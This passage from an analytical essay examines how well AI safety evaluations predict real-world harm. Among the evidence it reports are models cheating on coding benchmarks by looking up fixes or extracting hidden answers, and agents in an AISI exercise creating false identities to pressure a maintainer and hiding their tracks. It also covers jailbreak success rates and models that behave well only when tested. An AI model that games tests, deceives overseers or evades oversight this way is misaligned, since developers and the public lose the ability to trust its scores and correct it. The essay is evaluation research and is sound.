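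MetroHealth had the best AUC, but an alarm there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer. The right alarm setting also varied widely between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The table leaves out 10% to 30% of the sepsis patients at each site, who became septic within an hour of arriving and before the hospital had a blood count. The model's scores are unreliable for these patients, even if its AUC is high for everyone else.

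Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Although the study was large, Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the new alarm saved lives, which is the outcome that matters most. Hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

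### Virology scores and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from 2025, consists of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it. Risk assessors want to know whether a model with that score could help a beginner make a virus.

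Zhang and colleagues tested part of this by giving novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people took the written tests, alternating between tasks with access to several AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 did the coding tasks, each under just one of these conditions. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2%.

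As in the medical trial, models often did better alone than novices did using AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices using AI scored 25.3%. The sample was small, and some participants had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts. Most criminals would not have that experience, although a determined one could acquire it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All had the internet, and half also had the best models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble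 pieces of DNA and produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These counts are too low to rule out an effect of AI, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because both rates were much lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

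To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included using a pipette accurately and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of this range AI lowers the success rate, and at the top it more than doubles it. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share of people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI.

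For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Suppose 1,000 novices tried the sequence without AI and 66 succeeded, the same rate as in the control group. With AI, about 87 would be expected to succeed, but any number from 46 to 155 would be consistent with the interval. A risk modeller who used 46 would conclude that AI reduces the danger, while one who used 155 would conclude that it adds 89 capable people.

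The trial is more informative about very large effects, because its range for a typical laboratory task excludes the 3.4-fold increase that Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks. The two studies used models from the same few months, so the models' age doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that laboratory work requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The models also made mistakes, often suggesting the wrong DNA sequences.

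Real attackers would face some obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But they might have more time than the trial's eight weeks, more skill with AI and a newer model, so Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would require many more participants or easier tasks, because another 6% success rate would leave the same uncertainty.

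### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges are closer to real use than a set of puzzles is. Each range is a simulated computer network on which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack, step by step. The Institute cautions, however, that nobody is defending these networks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two agents each complete a 20-step attack in 60% of runs on an undefended range. They get the same score because stealth doesn't affect it. On a defended network, the first agent has a 1% chance at each step of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, and the second has a 10% chance. The first would then succeed in 0.6 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 49% of runs and the second in 0.6 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 7%.

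A failure on the range is easier to interpret than a success, as in the inability argument. To learn what a success means, evaluators could add defenders to the same network and rerun the same agents. The resulting success rate would still be for attacks on only one network, and many companies have weaker defences than a good exercise would include.

### Predicting misbehaviour from real conversations

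The best evidence that a test can predict behaviour in use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search or helping with a violent crime. If 25 in every 100,000 replies contain hateful content, the team predicts the same rate after release. Once the model is public, the same grader checks its replies to real users.

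The method needs no separate correction for how common each type of request is, because common requests appear often in a random sample of conversations. It estimates q and p together in the formula for expected harm, but it doesn't estimate h, so a rate of 25 in 100,000 refers to misbehaving replies, not people harmed.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, and the standard tests did so 54% of the time.

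These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the standard tests. Three of the standard tests' six misses were ties, in which both models scored zero for extremist content and the tests predicted no change. Without those ties, the standard tests were right in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16. The simulation still did better, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures.

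Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
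| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast would have been very valuable because it gave OpenAI warning that lying about tools was about to triple. The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues think most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including how the tools worked. They say they have since fixed one likely cause.

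A much simpler forecast is that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9, and nobody knows beforehand which categories will change. The simulation's advantage is that it can predict a change, which the simpler forecast never does.

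Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, which should have made this a strict test. But they then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts six weeks after the release, before looking at the real rates. The original forecasts were not significantly better than those from the standard tests (p = 0.13), but the revised ones were (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation, and this weakened the revised forecasts' result to p = 0.047. They report all of this openly and don't treat the final result as confirmation.

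### Rare harms and new abilities

Randomly sampling conversations finds ordinary failures but often misses rare ones. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, but this requires some idea of what to look for.

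Old conversations also contain few requests that would show how a new model uses its new abilities, because people don't ask a chatbot to do things it can't, such as manage their bank account. The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses what a real user might do next, such as rephrase a request or take bad advice. However, GPT-5.1 was the first model to pretend to search while using the browser as a calculator, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated audit would have caught this before release. This is a single, fairly common case, so it is weak evidence of how many others the audit would miss.

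Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions have consequences outside the conversation. The team had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation and a copy of the relevant code. In a test on internal coding work, another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Realistic simulations should help predict how often a newly released agent misbehaves, but the team hasn't yet shown that they do.

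OpenAI also supplied the models, the conversations and the grader. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader never detects a certain kind of lie, both rates for that lie will be zero and the forecast will look accurate. The sample of ChatGPT conversations excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

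### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Outsiders can already make forecasts of this kind. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to correct benchmark scores. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave more, only a little better than guessing. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so a newer public collection might produce better forecasts.

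Outsiders can't check forecasts of how a model will behave in use without access to data from after its release. To test whether benchmark scores predict this behaviour, a developer could give an independent group the model's scores before release, the expected rate of each kind of misbehaviour, and the rule used to derive those rates from the scores. The group would also record two forecasts for comparison, one from a simulation and one that assumes no change from the previous model. After the release, the group would draw its own sample of conversations, have graders who hadn't seen the forecasts check the conversations for misbehaviour, and publish the results whichever forecast was most accurate.

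Checking forecasts against one release would not be enough, because a single fault in a test can spoil the forecasts for several kinds of misbehaviour at once. The samples would also have to be large. If a model misbehaves in 5 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 will typically contain between 1 and 10 cases, which is too wide a range to distinguish a good forecast from a mediocre one. A million replies would contain about 50 cases, with a typical range of 36 to 64.

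For a medical chatbot, the group would also need to follow what people do with the replies. A grader who reads only the chatbot's side of the conversation would approve a correct warning about a brain haemorrhage, even if the patient then decided to stay at home. The group could ask developers to predict from their models' test scores how many people will choose the right care, and then test those predictions by repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with several current models.

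## Whether scores hold up when someone gains by beating the test

An adversarial incentive, meaning a reason to defeat a test or a safeguard, can make a carefully measured score misleading. The people in the medical trial had no reason to make a chatbot fail, and patients don't try to fool a sepsis alarm. But many safety tests concern situations where someone has such an incentive. Attackers want to get past a model's safeguards, developers want good scores, and some models get high scores by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task.

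### Repeated attempts

A safety score often gives the share of attacks that succeed on the first attempt, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A persistent attacker therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once against a model that resists 98% of attacks. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 10%.

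Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over requests, nine-tenths of which never work while the rest work 20% of the time. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times then has only about a 10% chance of succeeding. But attackers can also learn from their failures. An attacker who finds an approach that works 10% of the time will almost certainly succeed within another 90 attempts.

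Providers can also ban people. If a provider closes the attacker's account after 5% of failed attempts, each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 4.9% chance of ending in a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.29$$

This is much better than 87%, but an attacker with five accounts would still succeed about 82% of the time. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account, and bans don't work at all on a model attackers can download. Testing the model alone doesn't measure the effect of bans or of monitoring, which can help even after an attack on the safeguards succeeds if the provider notices in time to warn a victim or fix the weakness.

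Testers who try each prompt only a few times can easily miss a weakness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a common kind of test, with three tries per prompt. Every model scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1, and several had no failures on most prompts. But a prompt that produces a harmful answer 2% of the time would pass three independent tries 94% of the time. And the tries in this test weren't independent, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time.

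### Single prompts and whole conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five developers with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. They used 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so benefits when customers worry about model safety. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against nine of the models.

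| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same on single prompts, but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. They also succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-worst result on single prompts and the best in conversation. The reasoning setting also made a large difference, so a score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" means little unless the tester reports the setting.

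All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than against single prompts. This is odd, because an attacker in a conversation could open with one of the single prompts and try again if it failed. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used attacks of different difficulty, since Cisco's team had chosen the single prompts partly for their high success rates. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of letting an attacker adapt, but the changes in ranking are still a good reason to run both tests.

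Each model faced about 466 attacks in conversation, so a rate of 12% is uncertain by roughly 3 points in either direction, and probably by more because attacks in the same conversation are related. Several of the better models have rates too close together to rank. The attacks also included attempts to get profanity, which would usually do little harm. The table gives information about p in the formula for expected harm, but only for a curated set of attacks.

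Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that companies often put around them. Such filters can raise scores. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark with regularly renewed prompts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model. The best score for a model's own behaviour was 0.89. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That seems right, but Cisco's rates don't measure the risk that remains with filters on. To measure it, someone would have to attack the finished product.

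### Goodhart's law and the SWE-bench audits

Developers use test scores to advertise their models and to decide what to work on next. Goodhart's law describes what can go wrong: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score can rise because the model has improved or because of a change that affects only the test. The score may be a good guide to the quality people care about before developers try to raise it, but they then tend to find changes that affect only the test, especially if those take less effort than improving the model.

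A developer can publish a misleading score without being dishonest. If a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same 100 items, the best result will be a failure rate of just under 6% on average, purely by chance. If the developer then releases that version and publishes its score, the score will be well below the model's true failure rate, even though it accurately reports the test result. Testing the chosen version again on new items would reveal the mistake.

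Developers also choose which results to publish. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they control what appears in system cards (the documents that accompany new models) and how much access outside evaluators get. He argues that developers sometimes benefit from alarming results, because a test showing that a model is good at hacking also shows that it is highly capable. So selective reporting won't always make a model look safer than it is.

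The best-documented case of a popular test going wrong is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model has to fix a bug without seeing the tests that check its fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after engineers removed bad problems from an earlier version. By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the model hadn't been asked to add. A model that could solve only the sound problems would score at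 most about 84%, so the best models had almost no room left to improve.

The models' training data also included some of the answers. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when a test uses public code that developers also use for training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Google's model reproduced the description of one problem and its fix, including line numbers, from only the problem's identification number. Models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, because the training gave them information about unstated requirements. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

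OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249.

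These counts make the 80.3% hard to believe. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that can pass a bad fix, but most have tests that can fail a good one. A model that solved every sound task and passed every lenient one would score about 77% by the first count and 75% by the second. To reach 80.3%, it would also need lucky guesses or knowledge of the hidden requirements. However, an outside auditor quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that only 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That would put the limit between 76% and 85%, so 80.3% might be legitimate.

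Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is and contamination makes it look stronger, but a developer can't assume that the two errors cancel out. For a capability that could be dangerous, underestimating the model is worse, because the developer may conclude from a low score that it needs no safeguards. Overestimating the capability would make the developer too cautious. But if the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination would make an unsafe model look safe.

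### Safety scores that track capability

Developers can also raise some safety scores by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

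Many of the correlations were high, including 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these safety benchmarks were at least as closely related to capability as capability tests usually are to each other. A company could train a larger model, score better on these benchmarks, and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

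On three other safety tests, which measured resistance to attacks meant to get past a model's safeguards, the correlation with capability was between −28% and −43%, so more capable models did slightly worse. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the correlation was −67%. Ren and colleagues found that people's intuitions about which tests would track capability were unreliable, and recommended that benchmark designers measure the correlation.

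A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still reflect a real improvement. A more capable model may give fewer wrong answers about medicines, which benefits patients whether or not the developer meant to improve safety. But this improvement shouldn't be treated as evidence about misuse, where the same capability may make the model more dangerous.

The models in that study are now old. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. They measured capability with two tests of general knowledge. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks but only 0.08 with resistance to attacks on safeguards. Its correlation with good behaviour in fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information was −0.44, although this shrank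 to −0.16 when the team included more models. The newer evidence doesn't support a general claim that safety scores only measure capability.

It does show how much depends on the scoring rule. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (how many of the model's "unsafe" verdicts are right) and recall (how many of the unsafe records it finds):

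$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. It may have refused more often or been too weak to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, the same model correctly recognised only 4% of the safe records, the worst result of the 18. A developer who wanted to present it as safe could publish the AgentHarm score and leave out the R-Judge result.

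Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise safe records on R-Judge seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Their own panels are still small, so their correlations are rough estimates too.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can exploit flaws in a test while taking it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, the coding-tool maker Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted internet use, the model's score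 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose answers it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It apparently could solve most of them but looked up the answers anyway. This account is second-hand. Cursor also sells a competing model, but its own model's score fell by a similar amount.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives models software tasks to estimate their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected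 answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of METR's 228 tasks taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

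METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on scores from the company being evaluated. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

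For some risks, a model's cheating is more informative than its time horizon. For example, a company that gives an agent access to its accounts needs to know whether the agent breaks rules when that is the easiest way to finish a task. However, METR cautions that the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. If it recognised 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, a true misbehaviour rate of 2% would appear as 0.2% in the test results. Testers could correct for this if they knew what share of tests the model recognised, but they have no direct way to measure it.

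Testers can make a test more realistic by copying real tasks, conversations and tools, but it is much harder to give the model the power it would have in deployment. Testers have to limit the damage that a model they don't yet trust can do, while a useful deployment has to let the model do things like spend money or change files that people need. A sufficiently capable model could look for that difference and misbehave only when its actions would have real effects.

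Such a model could behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, and wait for an opportunity that couldn't plausibly be part of a test. Making most tests look realistic wouldn't be enough, because the model would only need to recognise a few real opportunities.

Researchers can't easily check whether a model is able to recognise a test and behave differently in it. They could build one fake test and one fake deployment and compare how the model behaves, but both have to be safe, so a clever model could recognise both as tests. They might instead show that the model fails to tell the two fakes apart, and then argue that real deployment would be even harder to recognise. That argument is difficult to make because a single overlooked clue, such as a date, could let the model recognise the real deployment.

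The argument is about what a capable model could do, and isn't evidence that current models do it. A model would need a reason to misbehave as well as the ability to recognise an opportunity. Current models also have limits, which researchers can try to estimate by having people play a model that is looking for clues. Another model couldn't tell OpenAI's simulated coding sessions from real ones, which is encouraging about realism but doesn't answer the argument, because the sessions were still safe. Testers don't always manage to make tests safe, though, and in 2026 agents got out of their test environments.

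A model's comments about being tested are hard to interpret. Apollo Research, another group that tests models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test much less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or may recognise them and not mention it. METR saw the model reason considerably about the test environment. The model cheated openly enough that OpenAI noticed and reported it, which METR finds somewhat reassuring, but METR would worry if the next model appeared much better behaved. Such an improvement could come from better training or from the model hiding its cheating more effectively.

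### Repairs to the tests

Defenders of benchmarks can answer much of this by improving the tests. OpenAI recommends paying experts to write tasks privately. But outsiders could find faults in SWE-Bench Pro because many of its tasks were public, and a private test with the same faults might have gone on misleading people. One solution would be to keep new tasks private, let an independent auditor inspect them, and publish them when the testers replace them.

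Automation can make test prompts easier to replace. *AIR-BENCH Live* uses AI agents to write new prompts as governments pass new rules, and reports that these prompts need much less human review and are at least as difficult as the originals. Its scores for models without filters range from 0.17 to 0.89, so the test still separates good models from bad ones with the new prompts.

Testers can also adapt their attacks and report the success rate within a stated number of attempts, as Gray Swan's tracker already does for some risks. These changes help most with attackers and contamination. They help less with cheating, because testers have to find each loophole. They help least with a model that recognises tests, because it may recognise a new private test too.

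Modelling the harm pathway doesn't avoid the problem if the estimates come from the same scores. In the invented three-step attack described earlier, the estimated damage doubles if a system can solve the fourth benchmark task and not just the second. Even with perfect calculations, the modellers' estimate would be twice as high as it should be if the system had only memorised the answer to the fourth task. It would be too low if a more capable system deliberately failed that task.

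A test that measures success over many attempts can still be useful in a risk model, because the number of attempts is one of the model's inputs. But someone has to check the score before putting it into the model.

### What would settle the point

To measure how much these pressures distort scores, an independent group could give each current model a public benchmark and a set of new private items that experts judged equally difficult. A model that did much better on the public items would probably have seen some of them. The group would also need to run the tests with and without access to places where the answers might be, and read enough of the transcripts to learn how the models got their results.

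For attacks, the group could pay skilled people for each success and give them up to 100 attempts per campaign against the finished product, with its normal filters and bans. With 200 campaigns per model, it could estimate a success rate of 50% to within about 7 percentage points. Buyers could keep using the cheaper single-prompt test to compare models if it ranked them in the same order, but not if the order changed as much as it did in Cisco's study. Providers would then have to let the group compare its results with the attacks they detect in real use, because paid testers may be more or less persistent than criminals.

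Evaluation awareness is harder to settle. A developer could give a model real permissions in small steps, starting with actions people can easily reverse, and have outsiders compare its behaviour at each step with the forecasts from testing. A sudden rise in misbehaviour would be strong evidence that the tests had missed something, but steady good behaviour would be weaker evidence that they were accurate, because a model waiting for more power would also behave well.

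## Whether institutions reduce the harm or add to it

An AI system's output does no damage until it takes effect, and usually someone must first approve the code, stop the payment or follow up the tip. Institutional friction is the reviews, delays, rules and capacity limits that an output must get through. Where friction is strong, a large rise in model capabilities may cause only a small rise in harm. But an institution can also turn a crude calculation into a disaster, as the Australian and Dutch governments did with welfare payments.

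### The slowest step

Suppose a software team can write 50 changes a week, review 20 and release 10. If AI lets the team write 140, it still releases only 10. Slow steps can also limit harmful projects. In the laboratory trial described earlier, very few novices completed the virus-producing sequence with or without AI, probably because much of the difficulty was manual.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps as early adoption. The essay argues that diffusion can lag decades behind invention and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous,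 because organisations and regulators there change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" isn't meant to play down AI's effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide in September 2025, which describes a long causal chain between a rise in AI capability and its effect on society. On this view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are many places to intervene after a model exists. Their view is close to how risk modellers think about harm pathways, except that Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the steps to be slow.

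*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, argues more narrowly that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Both points seem right. Slow diffusion gives institutions time to act but doesn't ensure that they will. Friction also delays repairs, as it did at the hospitals that kept using Epic's old sepsis model.

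### More code, few more releases

The best measurement of a bottleneck so far comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

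| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

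Their explanation is that human work at each stage limits how much use the next stage can make of the extra code. They model a stage's output as a combination of the work arriving from the previous stage, X, and the human effort available at this one, H. A simplified version with equal weights is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponents follow from their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other (zero means not at all). If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Raising X to 2.8 increases output by only 24%, and an unlimited supply of code would increase it by 26%. But if the team raised X to 2.8 and also doubled its human effort, output would rise by 127%, so adding reviewers would help far more than adding code.

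The study measures output and provides little evidence about harm. Its measures of quality, such as ratings and downloads, are indirect and don't show whether the additional releases had more security flaws than usual. An attacker's malicious code may need only one person to run it and may never appear as a release. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software.

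A bottleneck also doesn't necessarily hold back more bad work than good. If a team has time to release only a tenth of what it writes and picks at random, it holds back useful and dangerous changes in the same proportion. To make each release safer, reviewers have to reject a larger share of the dangerous changes than of the useful ones. The study gives risk modellers a good reason not to assume that 17 times as much code means 17 times as much damage, but it contains no evidence that reviewers are rejecting dangerous changes at a higher rate.

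### A maintainer and a spam filter

Two incidents from July 2026 are more direct evidence, because in both an agent did something harmful and a check stopped it.

In one incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a hacking exercise, with internet access open and the developers' filters switched off, to find out the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

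In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it describes the margin in several cases as "narrow, resting on human vigilance".

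One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers catch such attempts. An agent, like any persistent attacker, can try many projects, and if one maintainer approved the code, many people might install it without checking it themselves.

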